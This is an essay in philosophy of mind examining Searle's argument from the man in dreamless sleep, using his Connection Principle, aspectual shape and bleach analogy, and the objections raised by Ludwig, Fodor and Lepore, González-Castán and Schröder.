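# What makes it true that a sleeping person has beliefs, and whether physical facts alone can fix what a mind represents

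## What is being asked about the sleeper

A man in deep, dreamless sleep believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. He did not lose the belief when he dozed off and will not have to relearn it in the morning, yet at this moment he is thinking nothing. Philosophers of mind use cases like this to test their theories. If he has the belief now, something ought to make that true now, but philosophers disagree about what. Some look to his brain. Others look to the role a state of his brain would play in his reasoning and behaviour once he woke, or to his past and his surroundings, and some hold that no state could be about Denver without a tie to consciousness.

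The example comes from the philosopher John Searle, who asked of the sleeper in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) "what fact about him makes it the case" that he has such beliefs. The example is part of an argument that goes back to Searle's 1990 article *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, in which he objected to the way cognitive scientists explain human abilities by mental processes that nobody could ever become conscious of. His own thesis, the Connection Principle, is that every unconscious state that is really about something could in principle become conscious.

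Searle's question is what makes it true that the sleeper believes Denver is the capital of Colorado. What makes that belief true is a separate question, and an easy one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be. The sleeper's belief is true because Denver is the capital, which is a fact about Colorado and not about him. If Colorado moved its capital to Pueblo at three in the morning, his belief would become false, but he would still have it. A sleeping neighbour who thinks the capital is Boulder has a false belief, but he holds it just as firmly, and Searle's question applies to him too.

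The puzzle is what makes it true that a sleeping person has a belief. Suppose a man is asleep and someone outside his bedroom says, "He believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado." This is a claim about the man, and it is itself true or false.

### The terms of the question

A belief that a person has while not thinking of it is a *standing belief*. Most beliefs are standing beliefs most of the time. A woman at her desk believes that her bicycle is in the cellar, though she has not thought about it all day. When she gets up to leave and thinks "it's in the cellar", she has an *occurrent thought*, one that is taking place now. The same distinction applies to desires. Someone may want for months to propose to a partner, but be busy with other things for most of that time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "occurrent" from "conscious", because an attitude can be influencing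 what a person does while he fails to notice it and his friends see it plainly.

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. A worry about tomorrow's dentist appointment has intentionality. A mental state can also be about something that does not exist, such as El Dorado. The *content* of a state is what it represents, which in English is usually given by a clause beginning with "that". Charles Siewert, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality*, explains content as what two people share when they believe the same thing. Different attitudes can also have the same content, as when one man believes that he will soon be bald and another only fears it.

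Two beliefs can be about the same thing and still differ in content. The Democratic Party held its 1908 convention in Denver. If the sleeper has never heard of this, he believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado but does not believe that the city of the 1908 convention is, although they are the same city. An answer therefore has to explain why his belief has this content rather than a closely related one, and finding something in him that connects him with Denver is not enough to do that.

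The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "conscious". A state, such as a toothache, is *phenomenally conscious* when there is something it is like to be in it. A state is *access conscious* when its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. A shopper's knowledge that the bakery closes at six is access conscious if she can mention it, plan around it and walk faster because of it, whether or not it feels like anything to have that knowledge. Searle accepts only the phenomenal sense, so when he calls a state unconscious he means that there is nothing it is like to be in it.

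Neither kind of consciousness seems to be present in the sleeper's belief. There is nothing it is like for him to believe anything just now, and he cannot draw on the belief in reasoning or speech, unless it counts that someone could wake him and ask. Some things one might call mental do continue during sleep. Siewert points out that people in some way sense the position of their limbs even in dreamless sleep, though this presumably doesn't feel like anything to them. Real dreamless sleep may also sometimes include some experience, but Searle excludes this by stipulating that the man in his case is completely unconscious.

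The last term is *functional description*, which describes a state by its causes, its effects and its links to other states. Pain, the usual example, is caused by injury and leads to wincing and a wish that it would stop. A functional description of the Denver belief would include atlases and teachers among its causes. Its effects would include answering "Denver" to a certain quiz question and, in someone who also wants to protest outside the state legislature, buying a ticket to Denver. Hardly any of this happens during sleep. A functional description of the sleeper must therefore be largely about what *would* happen, and one may reasonably wonder whether such facts are enough for the sleeper to have the belief.

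A functional description may describe a belief partly by its relations to other mental states. *Mental Events* (1970), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, illustrates the difficulty of defining a belief without them, by outward behaviour alone. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he produces the sound "Yes" when he hears "Is there life on Mars?" That shows the belief only if he understands English and produced the sound on purpose, in response to what the question meant. Every repair to the definition adds another mental condition.

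### Four relations between the brain and the belief

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the man's brain has something to do with his belief. But this could mean at least four different things, and a good argument for one can be a bad argument for another.

Causing and constituting are the easiest to confuse. A cold night causes a pond to freeze, but the pond's being frozen consists in its water molecules having settled into a rigid lattice. Similarly, a geography lesson thirty years ago may have caused the sleeper's belief, but nobody supposes that his believing it tonight consists in that lesson. Philosophers blur the difference when they use the phrase "in virtue of" for both relations. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, notes that the phrase sometimes indicates a cause and is also common in a constitutive sense, as when one says that a table is solid in virtue of the relations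 among its atoms.

In the examples of the pond and the lesson, the cause came first, so it is easy to distinguish from what the fact consists in. Timing is less help with brains and minds. Searle holds that the behaviour of neurons causes consciousness, and also that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain those neurons belong to. So on his view the cause need not end before the effect begins.

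"Makes it the case" has the same double meaning as "in virtue of". Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher who accepts the Connection Principle but rejects Searle's argument for it, brought this out in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle* (1993) by asking what it would take for brain facts to be sufficient for a belief. They might be logically sufficient, as being a brother is sufficient for being a sibling, because the one fact entails the other without the help of any law of nature. Or they might be causally sufficient, which means that, given the laws of nature, they are enough to bring the belief about. A spark in dry gunpowder is causally sufficient for an explosion, though a spark without an explosion involves no contradiction. Ludwig observes that the causal and logical questions have different answers even for someone who is awake. If one asks what causes her thought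 to have its content, the answer, for anyone who is not a dualist, is something in her neurophysiology. If one asks what logically constitutes its having that content, there may be no better answer than that it has it. Ludwig saw no reason, without further argument, why the same answers should not do for someone asleep.

Identity is a stronger claim than either. The death of Scott and the death of the author of *Waverley* are one event under two descriptions, and Davidson held that every mental event is likewise identical with some physical event. He also held that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. A particular thought about Denver may therefore be a particular firing of neurons, even if there is no strict law that firings of that kind are always thoughts about Denver. But his theory is about events, and he left open whether it extends to states. When the man wakes and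 thinks of Denver, his thinking is an event, so the theory covers it. His belief at four in the morning looks much more like a state, and Davidson's argument does not settle what, if anything, it is identical with.

Mental facts *supervene* on physical facts if there can be no mental difference without a physical one. Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), illustrate the idea with a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the molecules. But only the copy is a forgery, so being a forgery does not supervene on the molecules of the canvas. It depends on who painted each canvas. If the sleeper's belief is like the arrangement of colours, then a man whose brain matched the sleeper's molecule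 for molecule would have to believe the same thing about Denver. If it is like being a forgery, he might not.

The "cannot" in the definition can be stronger or weaker. By a law of physics, two metals cannot differ in how well they conduct electricity without also differing in how well they conduct heat, but we can suppose that the law might have been different. Even dualists, who think that mind and body are separate things, can accept that mental facts supervene on physical ones in this weaker sense, as a matter of natural law. They disagree with physicalists about whether the connection is any stronger.

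Supervenience is also much weaker than it sounds. In Bennett's example, the fact that two and two make four supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, only because the arithmetic cannot vary. Sara's clothes have no part in making the arithmetic true. So even if we could show that beliefs never vary without some variation in the brain, we would not yet know what a belief consists in.

Supervenience also does not guarantee that anyone could work out the mental facts from the physical ones. Davidson illustrated this with a consistent formal language, a system of symbols with fixed meanings, that can express some arithmetic and describe the spelling of its own sentences. Two sentences of this language cannot differ in truth without differing in spelling, since the same string of symbols with the same meaning is not both true and false. Truth in the language therefore supervenes on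 spelling. But the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no predicate in such a language, however complex, applies to all and only its true sentences. Someone could know the spelling of every sentence and still be unable to define, in the language's own vocabulary, what the true ones have in common. He would have no general way to deduce which sentences are true from their spelling.

Davidson compared the physical vocabulary to spelling and the mental vocabulary to truth. He warned against taking the analogy too far, because Tarski had a theorem and Davidson had no proof about minds. The analogy still seems to me sufficient to illustrate what is possible.

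If beliefs are related to neurons as truth is related to spelling, a neuroscientist with a perfect map of the sleeping brain could have all the facts the man's belief depends on and still be unable to deduce the word "Denver" from them. She would fail because beliefs can't be defined in neural terms, and her failure would not show that the brain fails to determine what the man believes.

### Why the man has to be asleep

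The puzzle also arises for people who are awake. Searle uses the example of his own belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, at moments when he is awake but thinking of something else. He compares it with the myelination of his axons, the fatty sheaths that insulate his nerve fibres. Both have something to do with his brain, and neither is conscious. He also supposes that the sheaths are essential to his having a mental life. The question is what makes the belief a mental state when the myelination is not one.

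When someone is awake, though, it is always tempting to use his consciousness to explain what his beliefs are about. If a waking man is asked for the capital of Colorado, he consciously thinks of Denver, and one can use the content of that thought to explain what his belief was about a moment earlier, when he wasn't thinking of it. Even while he is thinking of his lunch he is conscious of something, and one might suspect that this consciousness somehow gives content to the rest of his mind. His behaviour helps as well, since he talks, points at maps and buys tickets.

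When the man falls asleep, he loses all of that but keeps his belief. His neighbour, who thinks the capital is Boulder, may be asleep too. Both may be lying still with blank minds, yet only the first man believes that the capital is Denver. Conscious thought cannot account for this difference, because neither man is having any. Searle concluded that the only facts there could be about a man in this condition are neurophysiological.

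## Searle's argument from the man in dreamless sleep

Searle accepts that there is nothing in the sleeping man but neurophysiology. But he thinks that every belief has a feature that neurons, described as neurons, lack. He therefore argues that to believe something while asleep is to have a brain that can produce certain conscious thoughts, rather than simply to have neurons in some state that neuroscientists could identify.

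The argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* has seven steps, though Searle does not claim that they form a simple deduction from axioms. In paraphrase they are:

1. Being about something differs from merely behaving as if one were about something, and only what is really about something is mental.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires are really about something.
3. Every state that is really about something presents its object in a particular way, which Searle calls the state's *aspectual shape*.
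4. No description in terms of behaviour or neurophysiology can completely capture an aspectual shape.
5. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except neurophysiology.
6. An unconscious intentional state is therefore a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. What exists of it in the meantime is an objective feature of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts.

Searle's 1990 article gives the argument in only six steps. The book's fourth and fifth steps are the article's third and fourth, so critics who wrote about the article refer to them by the lower numbers.

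### What the belief has to be like

Searle distinguishes *intrinsic intentionality* from *as-if intentionality*. When water runs down a hillside, we can describe it as trying to reach the bottom, and as calculating the slope and the size of the rocks. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, because the water isn't really trying to do anything. A hiker who takes the same route because she wants to reach the valley has intrinsic intentionality, because her desire is really about the valley, however anyone else describes her. Searle insists on the distinction because people can describe anything as if it had a mind, and without the distinction everything would have one.

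Searle classes the sleeper with the hiker. He holds that we are speaking literally when we say that a sleeping man believes that George Bush is president (Searle was writing in the early 1990s), or that a waking man has a repressed hatred of his father, because these claims would otherwise explain nothing. Suppose the second man never answers his father's letters, and a friend says the hatred is why. If the man only behaves as if he hated his father, the friend has described his behaviour again without explaining it.

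Aspectual shape is easiest to notice in perception. A driver sees the car ahead from behind, as red and as having a certain outline. Thoughts have the same feature. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both the planet Venus, but a man may believe that the bright thing in the sky is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star. Searle adds that the aspect has to matter to the man himself and can't just depend on the words an observer chooses for him.

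So if the sleeper literally believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, his belief must represent the city as Denver and not as the site of the 1908 Democratic convention. It must do so even while he is asleep and not thinking of the city as anything.

### The contradiction, and bleach

A thirsty man who walks to the tap walks towards water and towards H2O at once, so his walking can't settle which of the two he wants. Searle thinks that facts about neurons can't constitute the difference either. On this view, a complete list of the cells, connections and firing rates in the sleeper's brain would not include the fact that he thinks of the city as Denver. Searle allows that someone with perfect knowledge of the causal laws might be able to infer this fact from the list, but it would still be a different fact from those on the list.

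The sleeper is a puzzle because three claims seem to contradict each other. His belief has an aspectual shape now, nothing exists in him now except neurophysiology, and neurophysiology can't constitute an aspectual shape.

In *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, González-Castán (1999) points out that Searle rejects the idea that an unconscious belief is a conscious one with the consciousness taken away. On that view, the belief keeps its shape during sleep, as a table does in a dark attic. Searle holds that during sleep there is only the brain, whose neurons and synapses have no aspectual shapes.

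Searle's solution is to reconsider what it could mean for the belief to keep its shape overnight. When the man wakes up and consciously thinks that Denver is the capital, he thinks of the city as Denver, and Searle sees no mystery about the shape of that thought. In the sixth step, he concludes that the sleeping man's belief has its shape only in the sense that it is a possible content of consciousness. The seventh step adds that, while the man sleeps, his brain contains something that can cause the conscious thought.

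Searle compares the sleeper's belief with bleach and poison. A bottle of bleach on a shelf is not whitening anything, even faintly. When we call the liquid bleach, we describe its chemical structure by what it can do to a shirt. In the same way, when we say that the sleeper believes that Denver is the capital, we describe something in his brain by the conscious thoughts it can produce.

Something can also block a capacity without removing it. Bleach is still bleach if its cap is glued on, and Searle holds that a belief is still a belief if repression or brain damage keeps it from ever becoming conscious. He calls states that could in principle become conscious *shallow unconscious*, and supposed mental states that could not, even in principle, *deep unconscious*. He concludes that no deep unconscious intentional states exist. This conclusion depends heavily on what "in principle" means, since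 a belief that brain damage keeps from consciousness still counts as one that could in principle become conscious.

Searle finds some irony in this, since philosophers introduced dispositional accounts of belief to avoid mentioning consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the traditional version, on which believing something consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways, such as agreeing when someone else says it. Two standard objections concern a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but has every reason to hide it, and a recently paralysed woman who can no longer act on her beliefs. Searle's version handles both cases easily, because it treats belief as a disposition to have conscious thoughts. The Muscovite can think that the purges are wrong while he applauds them, and the paralysed woman can still consciously think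 what she believes.

Still, the comparison with bleach doesn't explain why a brain state should be called an unconscious *mental* state just because it can produce a conscious one. González-Castán observes that a seed can produce a tree, and that drought or poor soil can prevent it from doing so, but nobody calls a seed an unconscious tree. He also complains that poison acts on an animal that already exists, whereas the brain state has to bring the conscious thought into existence. This complaint seems weak, because a match can produce a flame that didn't exist before, and that capacity is as ordinary as being poisonous. The seed objection is harder to dismiss. We use the word "poison" for the substance that kills and not for the death, but Searle needs the word "mental" to apply both to the conscious thought and to the brain state that causes it.

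Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, concludes that on this account unconscious states are only derivatively mental. That is hard to reconcile with the second step, according to which the sleeper's belief is as really about Denver as any conscious thought. Searle could reply that the liquid in a bottle is literally bleach even while it is whitening nothing, and that the sleeper can literally have a belief in the same way. This reply seems fair as far as it goes, but it keeps "he believes that Denver is the capital" literally true by making it a truth about what his brain can do. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that the potential consciousness of a state does not preserve its aspectual shape as actual consciousness does. If he is right, Searle has removed the contradiction by giving up the claim that the belief has an aspectual shape while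 the man sleeps.

### Ludwig's dilemma

The sixth step does not obviously follow from the first five. Ludwig supplied the missing reasoning on Searle's behalf. The sleeper's neurophysiology alone is not enough to give his belief an aspectual shape. Since the belief has one, it must have it through a relation to something else. Only a relation to a conscious thought could do this, and the only relation that would count is that of being a possible conscious thought.

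Ludwig mentions in passing that the word "only" is a weakness, since perhaps nobody has yet thought of the right alternative. Fodor and Lepore are ruder in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, where they complain that Searle doesn't explain why potential consciousness, rather than the relative humidity or the time of day, should distinguish real intentionality from the fake kind.

*Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions to define intentionality without mentioning consciousness. A thing's proper function is roughly what it is there to do, as a heart is there to pump blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a similar theory with the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets guide the bacteria towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from surface water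 whose oxygen is toxic to them. One might therefore say that the magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is, although the bacteria presumably have no conscious thoughts about it.

Searle would probably ask what gives the magnets' representation its aspectual shape, the particular way it represents its object. The magnets guide the bacteria north, down and away from oxygen all at once, and it is hard to see why they should represent one of these and not the others. So it is an open question whether functions can determine aspectual shape, which Searle thinks only consciousness can do. But he needs to show that they can't, and the example of the sleeper is not enough to show this.

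Ludwig's main objection is to the claim that the neurophysiology is "not sufficient". This could mean that the facts about the sleeper's neurons do not logically entail that he has a belief about the city as Denver, which Ludwig is willing to grant. But the neurons may still be causally sufficient for him to have a belief with exactly that aspectual shape. In that case, his neurophysiology accounts for the belief while he sleeps, and we don't need to appeal to thoughts he might have after waking.

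Searle therefore needs to say that the neurons are not even causally sufficient. He could say that neurons are never causally sufficient for an aspectual shape, but this would also apply to people who are awake. A woman consciously thinking of Denver also has only a brain in her skull, so her neurons would not be sufficient for her thought. Searle can't accept this, because he writes in the fourth step that neurophysiological facts are "always causally sufficient for any set of mental facts".

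Searle could say instead that neurons are causally sufficient for conscious thoughts and their aspectual shapes, but that the neurophysiology of unconscious states is not sufficient for any aspectual shape. This may be true, but it is what he was trying to prove. A linguist might think that all English speakers follow certain grammatical rules they could never become conscious of, and that the neurophysiology of these unconscious states is enough to make them about grammar. If Searle assumes from the start that it isn't, he assumes she is wrong without giving an argument.

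Ludwig argues that Searle made a point about concepts and then used it as a point about causes. We can't define aspectual shape in the vocabulary of neurons, but this doesn't show that neurons don't produce it. If it did, it would show that they don't produce it in people who are awake either.

Searle had already replied to objections of this sort when he answered the commentators on his 1990 article. He said that aspectual shape always exists in neuronal structures, just as neuronal structures exist in molecular ones, but that specifying the neuronal features does not yet specify the aspectual shape. Ludwig asks what "specifying" means here. Searle agrees that neuronal facts are causally sufficient for the shape, so specifying the shape must take more than describing causally sufficient facts. He must mean that a description of the neurons does not entail a description of the shape. This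 is the same logical insufficiency as before, and it doesn't imply that the shape is absent while the man sleeps.

The comparison with molecules helps Ludwig. Specifying all the molecules in a man's head does not yet specify his neurons, but nobody infers that he has no neurons now, or that he has them only in the sense that his molecules could produce some later.

A defender of Searle might still argue that when a waking woman thinks of Denver, her neurons cause a conscious thought, and that thought is what has the aspectual shape. The sleeping man has no such thought. If his neurons are causally sufficient for an aspectual shape, what have they caused that could have it?

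The obvious answer is that they have caused a belief. Searle excludes this answer with his fifth step, which says that there is nothing in the sleeper except neurophysiology. But he counts conscious thoughts as real, higher-level features of the brain, so the fifth step can't by itself exclude higher-level features. Searle would need a separate reason to exclude unconscious ones, and he gives none. The fifth step looks obvious because we imagine cells when we imagine the sleeper's silent brain, but we would also imagine cells if we imagined the brain of someone wide awake.

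Ludwig admits that he finds Searle's intuition appealing, and he accepts the Connection Principle. He thinks Searle asked the right kind of question, but should have asked what makes an unconscious state this person's and not somebody else's, rather than what gives it its aspectual shape. Ludwig left the argument for another occasion, but we can guess how it might begin. A pain belongs to whoever feels it, but nobody feels an unconscious belief. Suppose that surgeons moved the relevant piece of a man's brain into his neighbour's skull and connected it up there. It would be natural to say that the belief now belongs to whichever man would consciously think that Denver is the capital, rather than to the man whose skull it is in.

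That is some reason to tie unconscious beliefs to consciousness, though not a conclusive one. It would be nearly as natural to say that the belief belongs to whichever man would use it in his reasoning and behaviour, an answer based only on the belief's functional role.

### Things he has never thought about

Suppose we set aside Ludwig's objection and accept Searle's positive account, that the sleeper believes Denver is the capital because something in his brain can cause the conscious thought that it is. This account faces a problem because his brain can cause a great many conscious thoughts. Suppose he has never considered whether Denver is bigger than his kitchen. If his daughter asked him at breakfast, he would immediately think that it is. So even while he sleeps, his brain can cause that thought in the right circumstances, which raises the question of whether he already believes it.

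The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes *dispositional beliefs* from *dispositions to believe*. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds and retrieves when it comes to mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that one does not have yet. The sleeper has a dispositional belief that Denver is the capital of Colorado, because he learned it at school and never forgot it. He is only disposed to believe that Denver is bigger than his kitchen, and he will form that belief when his daughter asks whether it is.

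Some would describe the kitchen differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that researchers sometimes speak of "tacit" beliefs, such as the belief that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. One might say that the sleeper tacitly believes both this and the fact about the kitchen, though he has never thought of either.

But other cases are much harder to explain this way. Suppose it starts snowing at three o'clock, while the man is asleep. When he wakes and looks out of the window, he will consciously think that it has snowed. His sleeping brain can cause that thought, provided that there is snow outside and he opens his eyes, but at four he surely has no belief about the snow. Similarly, the neighbour thinks that the capital of Colorado is Boulder, but at breakfast his wife will read to him from an almanac, and he will consciously think that it is Denver.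 If a man believed whatever his brain could make him consciously think in some circumstances or other, the neighbour would already believe that Denver is the capital, just as the sleeper does.

While going through the options in a quiz, the neighbour may even have consciously considered the thought that Denver is the capital and rejected it. Fodor and Lepore point out that a state is a belief rather than a doubt at least partly because of its causal role in a person's mental life. So Searle needs a capacity to produce thoughts in which the man takes it to be true that Denver is the capital, not just a capacity to have the thought.

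Searle could handle the snow and almanac cases by requiring that the brain produce the thought without any new information. This would not help with the kitchen case, where the daughter asks her father a question but tells him nothing. It would also count the results of calculations as beliefs. With a pencil and a minute to spare, the sleeper could work out that 17 times 23 is 391 without any new information. It would be strange to say that he has believed this since he learned to multiply.

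A better reply would use Searle's own example of bleach. Manufacturers make bleach from chlorine and caustic soda, so a storeroom stocked with both can give rise to bleach but contains none. Searle could say that the sleeper's brain already contains something that produces the Denver thought, but only the ingredients of the thought about the kitchen. This is more or less Audi's distinction. It also fits what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the representational approach to belief, on which someone who learns a fact stores a representation of it and retrieves that representation when he needs it.

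In a passage that González-Castán quotes, Searle calls memory "a mechanism for generating current performance", which draws on past experience, and rejects the view that it is a library or filing cabinet of representations. But the past experience may be enough for his purposes. A particular geography lesson left the sleeper able to think that Denver is the capital, and there was no lesson about Denver and his kitchen. This seems the best answer open to Searle, although it will be awkward to apply when someone has put a belief together from many experiences and can't point to any lesson.

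If he gives this answer, however, consciousness plays no part in separating what the sleeper believes from what he doesn't. The Denver thought and the kitchen thought would both be conscious. They differ in how the brain would arrive at them. A philosopher who thinks unconscious beliefs have nothing to do with consciousness could draw the same distinction.

The sleeping man also has the ability to produce conscious thoughts in the cases of the kitchen, the snow and the sum, but those abilities are not beliefs. So the ability Searle cites can be at most part of what makes the man believe that Denver is the capital. This doesn't refute the Connection Principle, which could be true even if many abilities to produce conscious thoughts are not beliefs.

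### He has to wake up first

A brain in dreamless sleep can't produce conscious thoughts. The man has to wake up first, and his brain changes when he does. So one might doubt that the sleeping brain has the capacity Searle attributes to it. Perhaps it can only turn into a brain that has that capacity.

This distinction matters in other cases. Neither a baby in Ohio nor a sleeping Frenchman can speak French at the moment, but we say that only the Frenchman knows it. The baby could become a French speaker, but she would have to acquire something specific to French. The Frenchman only has to wake up, which he would also have to do to play chess.

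The example of bleach supports the same reply to Searle. If a bottle of bleach freezes overnight in the garage, it won't whiten a shirt until it thaws, but it is still bleach. Some poisons have to change even more. Methanol does most of its harm only after the body has converted it into other substances, but we still call it a poison. So the fact that the brain must change before it can produce the thought does not show that the sleeper lacks the capacity.

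Another problem is that the sixth step makes it sound as if the sleeper's state could itself become conscious when he wakes. Fodor and Lepore doubt that this is always possible, and give the example of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. When people in this condition guess at the word, their guesses have the right first letter and number of syllables more often than chance would allow. On a standard explanation, each word a person knows has a mental representation that can be more or less active. When the activity is fairly high, it influences the guesses, and when it crosses a threshold, the person consciously remembers the word.

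Fodor and Lepore point out that the representation has very different effects above the threshold and below it. If a mental state's effects partly determine what kind of state it is, then perhaps no state of having a word on the tip of one's tongue could have been a state of having remembered it. They compare this to a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content, though perhaps a particular whisper could not have been a shout. They don't claim to know whether this is true of whispers or of words, and they concede that the objection is technical. But if it is true of the sleeper, the state he is in while asleep could never have been conscious, and a different state with the same content replaces it when he wakes up.

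Searle might require only that some state with the same content could be conscious. Fodor and Lepore reply that nobody would disagree with him, since even linguists who believe in unconscious grammatical rules have conscious thoughts about those rules.

The seventh step offers him an intermediate position. It requires the sleeping state to be able to *cause* a conscious thought with the right aspectual shape, but not to become one. This avoids the problem about whispers and shouts. But it still conflicts with what the linguist believes, because her conscious thoughts about the rules come from years of studying sentences, not from the rules in her own head.

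Searle writes as if becoming a conscious thought were the same as causing one. González-Castán complains that Searle never explains how the two fit together. Ludwig also thinks Searle is wrong to present the seventh step as a further explanation of the sixth. If Searle wants an account that still holds when the sleeper wakes, he would do better to keep the seventh step and drop the suggestion that an unconscious belief is itself a possible conscious thought.

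González-Castán also asks which brain state would be the belief that Denver is the capital if the causal version were right. The state that produces the conscious thought can't already be the state in which the thought occurs, or there would be nothing left to produce. Something has to change the first state into the second, and another brain state is plausibly at least partly responsible. So at least two states help to cause the thought, and if both are the belief, the man seems to have the same belief twice.

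The same sort of process wakes both the sleeper and the neighbour, so it can't explain why, when asked for the capital of Colorado, the sleeper thinks of Denver and the neighbour thinks of Boulder. Something else in their brains must explain the difference, and that is the natural candidate for the belief.

But this physical difference between the two brains already existed at four o'clock, while both men were asleep. It is enough to lead one of them to Denver and the other to Boulder once they wake. Searle holds that it counts as a difference in what they believe only because of the conscious thoughts it can cause. Ludwig's linguist would say that the thoughts in the morning are our evidence of a difference in belief that existed all night. To refute her, Searle would have to show that facts about their neurons alone don't determine what each man believes.

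## Wanting water but not H2O, and whether brain facts can tell the two apart

In the fourth step of his argument, Searle gives his reason for thinking that neurons can't constitute what a man believes. His example is that a man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, although any glass that satisfied one desire would satisfy the other.

A four-year-old who has never heard of hydrogen wants water when she is thirsty, but it would be odd to say that she wants H2O. An adult who thinks H2O is an industrial solvent might even want water and be anxious to avoid H2O. She can't drink water without drinking H2O, but she still wants water and doesn't want H2O.

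### Asking her which she wants

As with the thirsty man, watching the woman walk to the tap won't settle whether she wants water or H2O. The obvious suggestion is to ask her. She will say yes to "Do you want water?" and no to "Do you want H2O?"

Searle replies that these answers are not enough, because they depend on what she means by the words. A man who knows "H2O" only as the name of a nightclub could give the same two answers, but his "no" would mean that he would rather stay in. Further questions would soon expose the misunderstanding, but someone would have to interpret his replies to those too. Davidson's example of a man who makes the sound "Yes" when he hears a question about life on Mars raised the same difficulty.

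If we offer the woman two glasses, one labelled "water" and the other "H2O", she will take the one labelled "water". This shows that she treats the labels differently, but not what she takes them to mean, which is what we were trying to find out.

Searle adds that "This is not an epistemic point." He means that her wanting water as water does not consist in anything she says or does. His point is not that we could never find out what she wants. A functionalist can agree with him so far, because a functional description also covers what happens inside her between the question and the answer.

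### The brain-o-scope

Searle next imagines a perfect science of the brain, with an instrument he calls a brain-o-scope. An observer puts it on the woman's skull and sees that she wants water but not H2O.

The screen of such an instrument would presumably show which cells are firing and how they connect, but nothing about water. To infer the desire from this pattern, the observer would need a law, established by earlier research, that people with this brain pattern want water and not H2O. Searle argues that because she would still be making an inference, a description of the pattern is not yet a description of the desire. He leaves open whether any such laws exist.

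All this may be true, but it is less clear what follows from it. Suppose a chemist points a similar instrument at a glass and sees a vast number of molecules, each with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. She too has to make an inference to conclude that the glass contains water, and she can't make it without knowing that water is H2O. But the water is not something in the glass in addition to the molecules.

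Heat is the other standard example. A review of Searle's book in The New York Review of Books uses both to explain *reduction*, which means analysing something described at one level in terms of a more fundamental one. A complete list of the positions and speeds of the molecules in a kettle would not contain the word "hot", yet the kettle's heat is just their motion. A philosopher who identifies mental states with brain states can treat the woman's desire in the same way. "She wants water" and "these cells are firing in this pattern" would describe the same state, even if nobody could translate one description into the other.

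Searle's own example supports this reply. The woman can think of the liquid as water without thinking of it as H2O, though they are the same liquid. If two different descriptions were enough to show that there are two different facts, her confusion about solvents would prove that water isn't H2O.

Searle even accepts something close to the identity for conscious states. In a note to his 1990 article, he writes that "the mental simply is neurophysiological at a higher level." He compares his contrast between the mental and the neurophysiological to a contrast between humans and animals, which doesn't imply that humans are not animals. So he thinks that a conscious desire for water can be a neurophysiological state, although a description of the cells would not mention the desire.

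### Knowing and being

Schröder objects that Searle's argument seems to rest on a confusion between claims about what there is (ontological) and claims about what we can know (epistemological).

Searle's passage about the brain-o-scope seems open to the charge, though it would be unfair to say that he mistakes our ignorance of a fact for the absence of one, since his imagined observer knows what the woman wants. Searle needs to show that neural facts do not constitute the aspect under which she wants the water. He argues that an observer would have to infer the aspect from those facts, but the chemist has to infer too, and the need for inference concerns how the observer knows about the aspect.

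Searle needs a relevant difference between desires and heat, which he discusses when he considers a brain configuration that everyone who wants water has. He agrees that scientists often define things by their microscopic causes, as they define colours by wavelengths, and that a perfect brain science could identify desires this way. But he thinks the identification works only if we suppose that the neural state still tracks the right conscious desire.

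The history of temperature suggests that we can learn to identify a state through conscious experience and later detect it where there is no such experience. People first judged heat by how it felt, and the earliest thermometers had to roughly match those judgements to be useful. Physicists now say that the centre of the sun is at about fifteen million degrees, though nobody has felt it. In the same way, neuroscientists might first find the neural state in people who consciously want water, and later find it in someone who is asleep.

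Searle has a better answer. When we identify heat with the motion of molecules, we can set aside how heat feels because the feeling is in us and not in the kettle. But if we identified the woman's desire with a pattern of neural firing, we might be setting aside how water appears to her. Searle holds that in conscious thought this aspect constitutes the way she thinks about water, so we can't set aside her point of view and still have the aspect.

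This is a fair point about a woman who is awake and thirsty, but it is much less useful for someone in dreamless sleep, to whom water does not appear in any way. If an aspect has to be a way something appears to someone, the sleeper's desires and beliefs have no aspects during that sleep. If it doesn't, Searle has lost his reason for treating aspects differently from heat.

Schröder also criticises Searle's distinction between being conscious of an object and having a conscious mental state. Searle needs this distinction to deal with the brain-o-scope. Suppose the woman learns from the screen that she has a desire she can't feel. If this made the desire accessible to consciousness, the Connection Principle would exclude very little, because a linguist's unconscious grammatical rules would also become accessible as soon as she read about them. Searle can say that the woman is conscious of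 her desire only as an object, as a patient is conscious of a shadow on an X-ray, and that she is not consciously wanting anything.

Schröder thinks this distinction fails to do what Searle wants. The distinction seems sound, since a patient can see a tumour on a scan without feeling it. But it separates two ways of being aware of a desire without explaining the desire's aspect, which is what makes it a desire for water rather than for H2O.

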